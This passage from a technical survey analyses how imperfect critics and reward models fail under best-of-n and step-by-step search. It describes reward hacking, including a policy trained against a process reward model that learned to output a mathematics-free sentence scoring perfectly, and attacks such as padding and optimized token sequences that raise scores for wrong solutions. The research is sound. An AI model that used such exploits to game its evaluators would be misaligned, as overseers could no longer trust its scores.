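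With Gaussian errors of equal variance, the correct group eventually wins. Let g_c and g_w be the densities of scores among correct and wrong candidates, and m the midpoint between their average scores. Then

g_c(s)/g_w(s) = exp(Δ(s − m)/σ²)

This ratio grows without limit as s increases, so a higher top score is more likely to belong to a correct candidate. As the pool grows, the top score rises and accuracy approaches 100%.

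Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves an exact formula for the accuracy of top-score selection when the correct share p is fixed. It is n · p · E[H(Y)^(n−1)], where Y is the score of a correct candidate and H(Y) is the probability that a random candidate scores lower. With a weak critic (Δ/σ = 1), the two assumptions give opposite results:

| Candidates | Accuracy with exactly one correct | Accuracy with one in five correct |
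|---|---|---|
| 4 | 55% | 38% |
| 16 | 26% | 56% |
| 256 | 4% | 80% |

For this critic, Dalal and colleagues' formula would stop the search at two candidates. If the correct share stays constant, using 256 candidates raises accuracy from 20% to 80%.

Even the falling column does not show that selection does harm, because the pool itself gets worse. With 16 candidates, the top-scoring one is right 26% of the time, while a random pick would be right 6% of the time. As long as the error is independent of quality, the top-scoring candidate is on average at least as good as a random one, whatever the shape of the noise, because a better candidate always has a better chance of getting the top score.

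Independent noise in a single selection cannot make a search worse than no search. So if search guided by perplexity really did worse than no search for Llama and Mistral, either repeated selection caused the losses or perplexity systematically favoured wrong steps. The second explanation is plausible, because fluent and familiar text has low perplexity whether or not it is correct.

### What makes wider selection backfire

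A reversal can occur if correct candidates become scarcer as the pool grows. This can happen in token-level steering, where the candidates are often the k most likely next tokens rather than independent samples. Raising k from 10 to 40 adds 30 tokens that are less likely under the base model. If most of them are bad continuations, the pool moves towards the one-correct case.

When the share is constant, everything depends on the very top of the score range. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, describe this with the ROC curve. For every possible score threshold, the curve plots the share of correct answers that pass against the share of wrong answers that pass. If π is the base model's accuracy and T′(0) is the slope of the curve at its origin, where the threshold is strictest, the accuracy of best-of-n approaches

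T′(0) · π / (T′(0) · π + 1 − π)

The slope measures how many times more likely a correct answer is than a wrong one to get an extremely high score. If the base model is right 20% of the time and the slope is 10, accuracy levels off at 71% as the pool grows. With a slope of 0.5, it levels off at 11%, which is worse than the 20% achieved without selection. The rest of the curve has no effect on this limit. Dorner and colleagues show that one therefore cannot, in general, use results from small pools to predict results from large ones. On one school mathematics problem, verifiers (critics that check finished answers) did about equally well with few samples, but their performance diverged as the number of samples grew.

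If errors are Gaussian but larger for wrong answers than for correct ones, answers with very high scores can be less likely to be correct than answers with lower scores. Suppose correct answers score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, wrong answers score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 1.5, and one answer in five is correct. An answer scoring 1.8 is then correct 36% of the time, compared with 13% for one scoring 4 and 3% for one scoring 5. A critic could easily behave like this if wrong answers tend to be stranger than correct ones and the critic is less reliable on strange text.

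If the errors are instead heavy-tailed, meaning that very large ones are rare but not extremely rare, the winner's true quality rises at first as more outputs are sampled, then sinks back towards the average. It doesn't fall below the average as long as the errors are independent of quality. If quality is Gaussian, an output five standard deviations above average turns up about once in 3.5 million samples. If one output in a thousand gets an error that large, a very high score nearly always comes from a big error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish cases where too much optimization is merely useless from cases where it is harmful, and prove that the tail of the error distribution determines which case applies.

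Systematic errors are the most worrying for safety, because they can tie high scores to harmful outputs. Imagine a critic that is almost perfect. The base model's outputs are unsafe 10% of the time, and the critic ranks nearly all of the unsafe ones at the bottom. But it gives its highest scores to a particular kind of harmful output that makes up 0.2% of the total. Best-of-n then returns unsafe outputs at these rates:

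| Candidates | Unsafe outputs returned |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 0.7% |
| 16 | 3% |
| 100 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 86% |

A test with three candidates would make this critic look excellent. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, give a measure of error that captures the problem. They study a softened best-of-n that draws one of the n candidates with probability proportional to exp(β · score), and their bounds on lost quality depend on

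ε_β = (1/β) · log E[exp(β · (true reward − score)²)]

As β approaches zero, this measure becomes the mean squared error. As β grows and the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n, the measure approaches the largest squared error on any output. Average accuracy is therefore the right thing to check only when β is small. If the critic in the example is wrong by 1 on the 0.2% and right elsewhere, the measure is 0.002 at β = 0, 0.05 at β = 5, 0.38 at β = 10 and 1 in the limit.

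Published measurements show both benign and troublesome errors. *UniScale* (2026) analysed one verifier's scores for 105,840 answers. Scores for wrong answers looked scattered rather than systematically high, and a correct answer outscored a wrong one about 81% of the time. If the errors were Gaussian with equal variance, the 81% figure would imply a Δ/σ of about 1.2 and a largest useful pool of only three answers. But that figure is an average over all pairs of answers, so it is very weak evidence about the one answer in a thousand that a large search returns.

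Iyengar found that several language-model judges shared errors. On average, they accepted a wrong answer to a MATH-500 mathematics problem 51% of the time. If eight judges made independent errors at that rate, at least six of them would accept about 15% of the wrong answers. The observed share was a third. Averaging over more judges removes independent noise but not mistakes that most of the judges make.

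The same critic can also do well on one task and badly on another. Weaver combines many weak verifiers into one score. Choosing the answer with the highest Weaver score gave 86% to 93% accuracy on MATH-500 with pools of 4 to 64 answers, but about 43% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Picking at random among the answers that a single judge accepted did better on GPQA, at 46% to 49%.

### Regressional and extremal Goodhart effects

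Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, divide it into four mechanisms:

- Regressional: the proxy is the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for noise.
- Extremal: selection reaches unusual cases where the usual relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds.
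- Causal: someone changes the proxy in a way that does not change the goal, as when a teacher alters students' grades.
- Adversarial: another agent with different aims takes advantage of the proxy.

The σ√(2 log n) bias is a regressional effect, which Manheim and Garrabrant consider unavoidable for any inexact measure. The critic with the 0.2% blind spot is an example of an extremal effect. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens the difference between the two effects to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and notes that extremal effects are harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply as optimization increases.

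The same work suggests using Bayes' rule against regressional effects, which amounts to shrinking each score towards the average. Shrinking corrects the overestimate in the winner's score, so it would help in the threshold example. But if the noise is equally large for every candidate, all the scores shrink by the same factor and the same candidate wins. Dalal and colleagues propose subtracting the estimated bias from the top score, but have not tested this. Their correction has the same limitation, since it can help a system decide whether to trust the winner but cannot identify a better candidate in the pool.

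Gao and colleagues used this distinction to interpret the overoptimization in their experiments. Gaussian noise alone would have kept the true reward rising, so they concluded that either the noise had a different shape or another mechanism was involved. They thought extremal effects were the main cause. For example, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, then keep rewarding length well after it stops helping. They did not distinguish this explanation from heavy-tailed noise, which is regressional by definition but can also make the true reward fall. They considered their models too weak to produce adversarial effects and warned that their results might not extend to models that could.

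### How often the true reward can change direction

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, try to describe every path the true reward can take as n grows. They replace each score by its percentile u among the base model's outputs, running from 0 to 1. Best-of-n picks an output at percentile u with density n·u^(n−1), so its average percentile is n/(n + 1). If r(u) is the average true reward at percentile u, the expected true reward of the winner is

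f(n) = ∫ r(u) · n · u^(n−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1

Their theorem states that f either moves in one direction or has exactly one turning point. Four patterns are then possible, depending on whether true reward rises or falls with the score at the two ends of the range:

| Pattern | f(n) as n grows | r(u) at the lowest scores | r(u) at the highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Rises | Rising or flat | Rising or flat |
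| Reward hacking | Rises, then falls | Rising | Falling |
| Reward grokking | Falls, then rises | Falling | Rising |
| Immediate decline | Falls | Falling or flat | Falling or flat |

Khalaf and colleagues state the theorem for any bounded, non-negative true reward, but it doesn't hold for all of them. One counterexample is r(u) = u − u¹⁰ + 0.5u¹⁰⁰. Outputs around the 77th percentile are good, those around the 98th are poor, and those at the very top are in between. The expected true reward is 0.41 for a single sample, peaks at 0.53 for n = 3, falls to 0.31 around n = 54 and climbs back to 0.46 by n = 1,000. It changes direction twice, even though this reward meets the table's conditions for monotonic improvement. The proof mistakenly applies a result about averages of a fixed function to a function that changes with n.

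The conclusion does hold if r(u) changes direction at most once across the percentiles. Even then, the slopes at the two ends do not fully determine the pattern. If r(u) peaks at a low percentile, best-of-2 can already have a lower true reward than a single sample. The true reward then falls from the start, although the table lists this case as reward hacking.

Khalaf and colleagues produced the rise and fall in two experiments. In the first, they generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the critic's scores run opposite to the true reward at the top of the range, so the fall was built in. The second experiment is better evidence. They trained small reward models to imitate a larger one, which stood in for the true reward, and used the small models to choose among 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Some of the small models trained on preference labels with 25% random errors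 led to reward hacking.

If there is only one peak, developers can look for it by measuring the true reward at different values of n, and Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune algorithm automates the search. The search requires true-reward labels for the highest-scoring outputs, which are rare in a random sample. A developer who labelled 500 random outputs would have a 37% chance of seeing no example of the blind spot described earlier.

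## How errors build up in step-by-step search

Best-of-n can only return an answer that the base model wrote in full, which limits how much harm a bad critic can do. Step-by-step search selects again after every step and builds on its earlier selections, so a bad critic can do far more harm.

### How far repeated selection can shift the output

Suppose the base model writes a particular output y with probability π(y). Best-of-n can return y only if at least one of the n draws is y, and the chance of that is at most n times π(y). Whatever scores the critic gives,

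P(best-of-n returns y) ≤ n · π(y)

The same limit applies to any group of outputs. If the base model writes a harmful answer once in a million tries, best-of-16 returns one at most 16 times in a million, even if the critic gives harmful answers its highest scores.

Now let the search choose the best of b candidates at each of T steps. The argument above applies to each step separately, so selection multiplies the probability of that step, given the prefix, by at most b. The probability of a whole output is the product of its T step probabilities, which gives

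P(step-by-step search returns y) ≤ b^T · π(y)

With b = 4 and T = 20, both procedures generate 80 steps. Best-of-4 can make an output at most 4 times as likely, while step-by-step search can make it up to 4^20 (about a trillion) times as likely.

The search reaches that limit only if the critic favours the same unlikely output at every step, but milder cases are still serious. Suppose a harmful answer has five steps, and the base model writes each one 10% of the time. The base model then produces the full answer once in 100,000 tries. If the critic overrates the complete answer, best-of-4 returns it about 4 times in 100,000. If the critic overrates all five steps, a step-by-step search with four candidates per step has a 34% chance of finding each one, and it produces the full answer about once in 200 tries.

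The KL divergence has similar upper bounds. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that best-of-n moves the output distribution by at most log n − (n − 1)/n nats. Selecting block by block moves it by at most that amount times the average number of blocks. For the 80-step example, the bounds are 0.64 nats for best-of-4 and 12.7 nats for step-by-step selection.

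These are upper bounds, although many earlier papers treated the best-of-n formula as exact. If the base model has only two outputs, both equally likely, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. A single step of reasoning often has only a few likely versions, so a real search may diverge from the base model by much less than 12.7 nats. For a method that selects among 16-token blocks, *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* reports bounds of 2.9 nats with two candidates per block and 27.7 nats with sixteen. The bound for best-of-16 on whole answers is 1.8 nats.

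A large shift is useful when the critic's estimates are accurate. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyses sequences whose reward is the sum of their symbols' rewards. Choosing the best of n symbols at each position finds high-reward sequences far more efficiently than choosing among whole blocks, and this advantage grows with block length.

### Small errors that add up

Errors can also build up when a system samples each step instead of picking the one with the highest score. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the base model writes random strings of the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, and any string without a *c* is acceptable. The system chooses each letter in proportion to its base probability times the critic's estimate of its value. With an exact critic, the system would write *a* and *b* equally often.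 If the critic overrates every prefix ending in *a* by 10%, the system writes *a* 52.4% of the time.

The bias is hard to notice in a string of 20 letters. Strings of 400 letters contain an average of 209.5 a's instead of 200, a shift of about one standard deviation. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the gap between the steered distribution and the intended one grows at least in proportion to the square root of the length, until it levels off.

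Errors at successive steps cancel instead of building up if the critic's estimates are the exact values for some other reward. Only the difference between that reward and the intended one remains. Value functions derived from a tuned model's probabilities have this property, but a value model trained by ordinary regression may not. This may be why Liu, Zhou and colleagues found that the derived functions worked better than a trained value model for choosing tokens.

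### Dead ends that outrank every viable prefix

Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, analyse the more common kind of search, which keeps the prefixes with the highest scores. They call a prefix viable if at least one continuation reaches the correct answer, and a dead end otherwise. In their model, a score is the true value plus a bounded bias plus independent Gaussian noise. They assume the noise is greatest at the start, when the final answer is furthest away, and never increases after that.

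A search that keeps one prefix goes wrong when some dead end outranks every viable candidate. For any cutoff λ, the probability of this is at least

Φ(λ/σ)^N₊ · [1 − Φ((Γ + λ)/σ)^N₋]

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of viable prefixes and dead ends. Γ is the largest lead that any viable prefix has over any dead end before noise. The first factor is the chance that no viable prefix gets noise above λ. The bracket is the chance that at least one dead end gets enough noise to finish ahead despite this lead.

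If one of 16 candidates is viable and leads the rest by 2σ, the formula gives a failure rate of at least 20% with the best choice of λ. The exact rate is 41% if all the dead ends have the same true value and no bias.

Keeping more prefixes helps, because w dead ends must then outrank every viable prefix to push them all out. In the same example, the search loses the only viable prefix at these rates:

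| Prefixes kept out of 16 | Keeping the top scores | Keeping prefixes at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 94% |
| 4 | 11% | 75% |
| 8 | 3% | 50% |

A wider beam therefore reduces the risk without removing it, and selecting by score still does much better than choosing at random.

The risk accumulates because the search has to avoid this failure at every step. If it loses its last viable prefix 5% of the time at each of 20 steps, it still has one at the end only 36% of the time. At 1% per step, it does 82% of the time. Joo and Klabjan's abstract also states that dead ends become more likely to get spuriously high scores as reasoning gets deeper, but this doesn't follow from their assumptions. If noise shrinks with depth, later steps are safer, other things being equal, although the chance of having failed at least once still grows.

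They also warn that generating more candidates may not help, since it adds dead ends as well as viable prefixes, but this applies mainly to small pools and to systematic errors. Their model draws candidates independently, with a fixed chance that each is viable, and adds noise from the same Gaussian distribution to every score. As with a single selection from a pool with a constant share of correct answers, a viable prefix will then nearly always score highest if there are enough candidates. The exception is when bias lifts some dead ends above every viable prefix even before noise is added.

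### Discarding a good branch and keeping a bad one

In a search that keeps several prefixes, wrongly keeping a dead end mostly wastes computation. The critic scores that prefix again after the next step, when there is more text to judge, and can still drop it. Wrongly discarding a viable prefix is permanent because the critic never scores it again. The two mistakes become equally serious when dead ends fill the beam.

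A final safety check can still reject a harmful answer that the search wrongly kept, but if the search has already discarded every harmless branch, there is no acceptable answer left to return.

A search can also recover from an error by erasing recent text. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) tests this at points where a small trained model tends to make an error. Continuing normally from these points gave a correct completion 33% of the time. Erasing the last token before continuing raised this to 37%, and erasing the last eight raised it to 79%. The prefix had evidently begun to go wrong several tokens before the visible mistake, so a critic could have given each of those tokens a high score and only later given a low one.

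Rohatgi and colleagues build a sampler around this idea. At each point it either adds a step or erases the last one, and it erases more often when the possible continuations score worse than the current prefix. If every estimate is within a constant factor of the true value and the sampler can score finished outputs exactly, the errors no longer build up with length. However, the running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of steps.

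### Guided search against independent samples

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, measured how these errors affect real searches. They tested two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, on school (GSM8K) and competition (MATH) mathematics problems. They used two critics, a value model and a PRM that judged whether each step was correct. The search generated eight continuations of every prefix it kept. They compared it with repeated sampling, which draws complete solutions independently, and allowed each method the same number of finished solutions.

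Their measure was coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution is correct. The figures below show the search's lead over repeated sampling for DeepSeekMath on MATH, in percentage points:

| Critic and number of finished solutions | Level 1 (easiest) | Level 3 | Level 5 (hardest) | Level 5, left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value model, 1 | +11.6 | +21.3 | +7.0 | +1.2 |
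| Value model, 32 | −3.1 | −15.6 | −23.9 | −32.8 |
| PRM, 1 | +8.5 | +12.1 | +2.5 | +5.0 |
| PRM, 32 | −11.6 | −42.5 | −37.8 | −39.1 |

The search did better in every case with one solution but worse in every case with 32, even though it generated about eight times as many steps. It lost most on hard problems, where a search would be most useful. The PRM's results may partly reflect its training data, which Yu and colleagues describe as noisy and missing some labels.

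The search fell behind on coverage, but this differs from overoptimization because its coverage still rose as it kept more prefixes. Some of the gap would appear even with a good critic, since solutions that grow from the same few prefixes are less varied than independent ones. And a user who receives one answer benefits from high coverage only if something can pick out the correct solution. More worryingly, coverage failed to improve and sometimes fell when the search held the beam at eight prefixes but generated more candidates to fill it.

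To find the cause, the researchers traced failed searches that had used the value model. They completed each partial solution several times and counted it as viable if any completion reached the correct answer. Between 77% and 89% of the failures were selection failures, in which the search had viable partial solutions to choose from at some step but kept none of them.

A further experiment replaced the strict ranking with random sampling that only slightly favoured high scores. With scores between 0 and 1, the weakest setting gave a top score only about 10% more weight than the lowest, so the search chose its eight prefixes from 64 almost at random. It still kept a viable prefix more often than the strict ranking did, by 6.1 percentage points on MATH and 11.2 on problems from difficulty levels left out of training. Independent noise cannot make a ranking worse than a random choice, so the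 critic must have been making related errors on similar prefixes or systematically scoring dead ends above viable prefixes.

Cinquin and colleagues found a much smaller disadvantage when they compared the accuracy of the returned answer. They used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model with its matching PRM on 23 sets of problems:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best-of-8, scored by the last step | 72.7% |
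| Beam search keeping 4 prefixes | 71.8% to 71.9% |
| Best of 6 candidates at each step | 71.6% |
| Best of 20 candidates at each step | 71.2% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% |
| Best-first search | 46.0% |

Beam search and Monte Carlo tree search were not significantly worse than best-of-8, but they generated considerably more text. This version of Monte Carlo tree search used only the PRM's scores for finished solutions, which were its most reliable. Choosing the best candidate at each step was slightly but significantly worse than best-of-8, and increasing the number of candidates from 6 to 20 did not help. Best-first search extends the highest-scoring unfinished prefix anywhere in the tree and stops at the first solution it completes, so it depends heavily on comparing scores from different depths.

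At least one of eight independent solutions was correct 79.8% of the time, so the PRM missed correct answers even when choosing among finished solutions. The study tested only one model and one PRM, which locates errors, so an accurate value model might have guided the search better.

### When the model's own confidence is the score

Ordinary beam search uses no separate critic. It keeps the partial outputs to which the language model itself assigns the highest total log-probability. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Optimism Correction*, argue that this total works as a value estimate. For an ideally trained model, they write

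log π(a_t | s_t) = Q(s_t, a_t) − V(s_t)

where s_t is the prefix, a_t is the next token and Q is the value of adding that token. With no reward until the end, Q(s_t, a_t) equals V(s_t+1), the value of the next prefix. When the terms are added up along an output, all of them cancel except the value after the latest token and the value of the prompt. Every candidate has the same prompt, so beam search ranks them by the value that the model's own probabilities imply. If the model is overconfident about a kind of text that it rarely saw in training, the search will tend to select that text.

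The researchers compared a beam of five with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the percentages of correct answers were:

| Version of the model | GSM8K, greedy | GSM8K, beam | MATH-500, greedy | MATH-500, beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 85.3 | 58.7 | 54.6 | 8.8 |
| Fine-tuned on worked solutions | 87.3 | 54.7 | 56.0 | 41.4 |
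| Fine-tuned with the correction | 86.7 | 87.9 | 53.4 | 60.4 |

The correction is an extra training term that raises the implied value of prefixes from the worked solutions. It had little effect on greedy decoding but fixed beam search, which suggests that beam search had been exploiting errors that hardly affected the choice of individual tokens. Another possible cause is length, because every extra token lowers the total log-probability, so summed scores favour answers that stop early.

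The problem is not universal. Even without the correction, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model scored 56.1% on GSM8K with beam search, compared with 48.7% with greedy decoding. With a smaller set of worked solutions, the correction improved the 7-billion-parameter model's beam search by only 0.4 to 3.8 points.

### Where step-by-step search wins

Joo and Klabjan's own experiments include cases in which guided search beats best-of-n. They used a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM with two small language models and budgets of 16 or 64 parallel solutions. In each cell, the first figure is the accuracy of best-of-n and the second is that of step-by-step search:

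| Model and budget | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 16 | 87.3 / 87.4 | 75.2 / 72.4 | 16.7 / 8.9 | 15.6 / 13.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 64 | 88.4 / 87.5 | 76.8 / 76.6 | 16.7 / 15.6 | 17.8 / 17.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 16 | 89.3 / 88.9 | 63.4 / 63.2 | 6.7 / 4.4 | 2.2 / 2.2 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 64 | 89.6 / 91.4 | 65.8 / 66.4 | 5.6 / 7.8 | 3.3 / 6.7 |

Search beat best-of-n in all four comparisons for Phi-3.5-mini at the larger budget, but in only one of the other twelve. The margins are small. On AIME, a competition with 30 problems a year, a gap of 2.2 points is two answers out of 90. The budget had a more consistent effect. The larger budget let search keep 16 prefixes instead of four, and its results relative to best-of-n improved in seven of eight cases. This fits the prediction that a wider beam loses fewer viable prefixes. Yu and colleagues'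 results show the opposite trend, but their measure counted correct solutions from repeated sampling that a critic might never have picked. Joo and Klabjan improved on plain step-by-step search in most settings with maximin search, which also favours keeping dissimilar prefixes.

Whether beam search beats best-of-n can also depend on which model writes the steps. *Fixing the Broken Compass* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that with Qwen2.5-3B, beam search solved 73% of MATH problems and best-of-n using a PRM solved 61%. With Llama-3.1-8B, beam search solved 56% and best-of-n 62%. The PRM was built on a Qwen model, so it may have judged Qwen's partial solutions more accurately than Llama's. In the paper's tests of Monte Carlo tree search, moderately wide and fairly shallow trees worked best, and accuracy fell when the search explored more intermediate steps.

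Two papers from 2026 show how much the critic matters, although their beam-search results compare critics rather than comparing search with best-of-n. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) tested critics on data analysis. As the search budget grew, accuracy went from 33.6% to 30.9% and then 32.4% with a 72-billion-parameter mathematics PRM, and from 35.3% to 38.0% and then 38.9% with a PRM trained for data analysis. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) trains a PRM on labels for both individual steps and final answers. In a beam of four prefixes with 12 continuations each, this PRM beat a critic trained only on final answers by 4.9% on both MATH-500 and Gaokao, a set of Chinese university entrance questions. The advantage was largest when the search considered the most continuations, so a wider search can help when the critic is better.

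## Systematic errors that search can find

The poor rankings that Yu and colleagues measured pointed to recurring errors rather than random noise. Recurring errors are more dangerous because a larger pool of answers is more likely to include one of the type the critic overrates.

Researchers attack learned critics to look for systematic errors. The attacks vary widely in the access and effort they need, and a search over a few ordinary samples may never reach an error that takes heavy optimization to find.

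### Three tests of process reward models

Tiwari and colleagues tested three PRMs for mathematics: Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and two versions of Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. Their first test involved no optimization. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, altered solutions or their questions in eight ways. Four of the edits left the reasoning intact, so the score should have stayed the same. The other four added a flaw or broke the link between solution and question, so the score should have dropped. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average changes were:

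| Edit | Qwen 7B | Skywork 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Adding words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Cutting words | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordering within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Swapping in an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Changing the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Adding an unsupported assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Removing the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Changes of style had little effect on either critic's scores, as should be the case. More worryingly, scores fell only modestly when the question was replaced with an unrelated one, which suggests that the critics often fail to detect whether a solution answers the question. Tiwari and colleagues write that Skywork reliably caught swapped questions and Qwen mostly did not, but their averages suggest the opposite, so it is unclear which critic did better. They conclude that current PRMs detect fluent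 text instead of verifying reasoning. That fits Skywork better than Qwen, whose score fell steeply for two kinds of flaw in fluent text.

For the second test, the researchers used the critics' internals to optimize sequences of tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. They fitted each sequence to eight solutions from the AIME 2024 competition and tried it on eight from AIME 2025:

| Critic | No added tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
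|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| Skywork 7B | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.25 |

The smallest critic failed completely, and its score stayed high when the researchers slightly altered the sequence. The larger Skywork model did much better, although eight solutions are too few to measure small effects.

Qwen's result is harder to interpret because the optimizer failed. Even on the solutions used for fitting, the best 100-token sequence gave a score of 0.44, compared with 0.66 for no sequence. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether inputs that fool the critic exist.

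Tiwari and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on AIME 2024 problems with the score from a process reward model (PRM) as the only reward. With the Qwen PRM, the score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The model's answers no longer contained any mathematics, only a statement that it would solve the problem step by step. The PRM scored this statement highly because it penalizes only mistakes, and the statement contains none.

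With the smaller Skywork PRM, the average score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%. To see what the critic was rewarding, the researchers rephrased the trained model's answers to AIME 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. This lowered the average score from 0.64 to 0.47, compared with 0.25 before training, so they attribute 43% of the gain to style. The other 57% remained after rephrasing, but accuracy was so low that it can hardly reflect better mathematics.

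This was a harsh test because the model could solve almost none of the problems before training. Training had very few correct solutions to reinforce, so it mostly reinforced the critic's errors. A search could also avoid the one-sentence exploit by returning only outputs that contain a final answer, but within a solution the same bias would favour an empty step over a useful one that might contain an error.

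### Padding and the limits of stress tests

In *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, Shihab and Afrin (2026) started from correct solutions to school mathematics problems and searched for edits that made the answer wrong but raised the score. They used a quality-diversity search, which keeps the strongest attack of each kind instead of many variants of the strongest one. They sorted the edits into 25 cells, one for each combination of five types and five sizes.

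The attack that worked against the Qwen PRM was padding, or adding harmless-looking steps that score well. There were 44 exploits across 107 problems when a solution's score was the mean of its step scores, and the largest raised the score by 0.294. There was one exploit when the solution's score was its lowest step score.

The arithmetic is simple. If a solution has k steps with mean score r̄, adding m steps with mean score ū changes the overall mean by

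m/(k + m) · (ū − r̄)

Adding high-scoring steps to a wrong solution can raise its mean step score above that of a correct one. For example, a wrong solution with four steps scoring 0.9 and one scoring 0.2 has a mean of 0.76. Five extra steps scoring 0.95 raise the mean to 0.855, above that of a correct solution averaging 0.85. The minimum step score stays at 0.2 however many of these steps the solution contains.

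In a control experiment, empty padding also produced exploits, so the padding did not have to be persuasive. Edits that only corrupted the mathematics produced none. Most gains were small. While 16.8% of the problems had at least one exploit, only 3.7% had one that raised the score by more than 0.1. On harder problems from MATH-500, using the minimum still allowed 19 exploits, but the largest gain was 0.020, compared with 0.232 for the mean.

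A developer can therefore remove most of this weakness by changing how the system combines step scores, without retraining the critic. But using the minimum step score has its own weaknesses. When Tiwari and colleagues used it with the Qwen PRM, the one-sentence answers received a perfect score.

How much padding raises the score also depends on the critic. On RLHFlow's PRM, the largest gain was only 0.005. But every exploit found on the Qwen PRM also raised the RLHFlow score at least slightly, so critics from different developers can share a bias. This matters for systems that combine several critics.

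Shihab and Afrin prove that even after developers have tested and repaired most of a critic's cells, the worst remaining cell can be as bad as the worst one was at the start. If repairs bring the severity of attacks down to ε in a fraction ρ of the cells, then at most a fraction 1 − ρ can exceed ε, which also limits the average severity. In a simulation with 576 cells and an initial worst severity of 1, the worst remaining severity was 0.62 after repairs to 96% of the cells, and 0.15 when only one cell was left unrepaired.

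A worst-case guarantee must also cover untested attacks. If no tested attack has severity above ε, every possible attack lies within distance r of a tested one, and severity changes by at most L per unit of distance, then no attack can be worse than ε + L·r. L and r are hard to establish for attacks written in ordinary language. When Shihab and Afrin used rough estimates for the Qwen PRM, the formula gave a bound of 0.48 until they had covered all 25 cells, well above the 0.294 that the worst attack in the archive had achieved. They present this calculation as an illustration, not a guarantee.

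Stress tests are more useful for finding errors to repair. After the PRM was fine-tuned on the exploits, a new search succeeded on 2 to 4 of 54 held-out problems, down from 8, and the largest gain fell from 0.333 to about 0.2. Training on randomly chosen attacks worked just as well. But all the exploits used for the repair were padding, so the experiment does not show whether the repaired PRM would resist another kind of attack.

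### Training a critic against an adversary

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, train a second model, the generator, to produce new errors as the process reward model (PRM) improves. The generator rewrites correct steps from worked solutions. It earns 1 point if the new step is wrong and the PRM accepts it, 0 if the PRM detects the error, and −1 if the step is still correct. The PRM earns 1 point for each correct judgement and −1 for each wrong one. Training alternates between the two models, and the PRM also continues to train on errors from earlier versions of the generator so that it does not lose the ability to detect them.

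The researchers used the finished PRM to guide four language models on five sets of problems. They report that it beat the strongest other PRM by an average of 3.4 percentage points overall and 5.3 points on JEEBench, a set of engineering entrance exam questions. Simple averages of their published results give smaller gains of about 2.3 and 3.1 points.

The PRM also worked well as a training reward, raising the accuracy of Google's Gemma-3-12B on MATH-500 from 76.8% to 86.8%, compared with 80.0% when the model was trained on the correctness of final answers. Training against a PRM therefore does not always go as badly as it did for Tiwari and colleagues. The starting model matters too, since Gemma could already solve most of these problems.

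These results show that the critic became more useful, but not how hard it is to fool, because Juneja and colleagues did not train a new attacker against the finished PRM. They found errors that it missed, such as a solution that applied a theorem about alternating series to a series that did not alternate. They suspect that the generator had trouble producing mistakes of this type, and the training can only cover errors that the generator produces.

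### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

Researchers have trained new attackers against defended programs for the board game Go, which have much stronger critics and search than the systems in the language-model experiments. The main target, KataGo, is a leading open-source program. One part of its neural network proposes moves and another, the value network, estimates the chance of winning. A Monte Carlo tree search combines the two, and its length is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines. At 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

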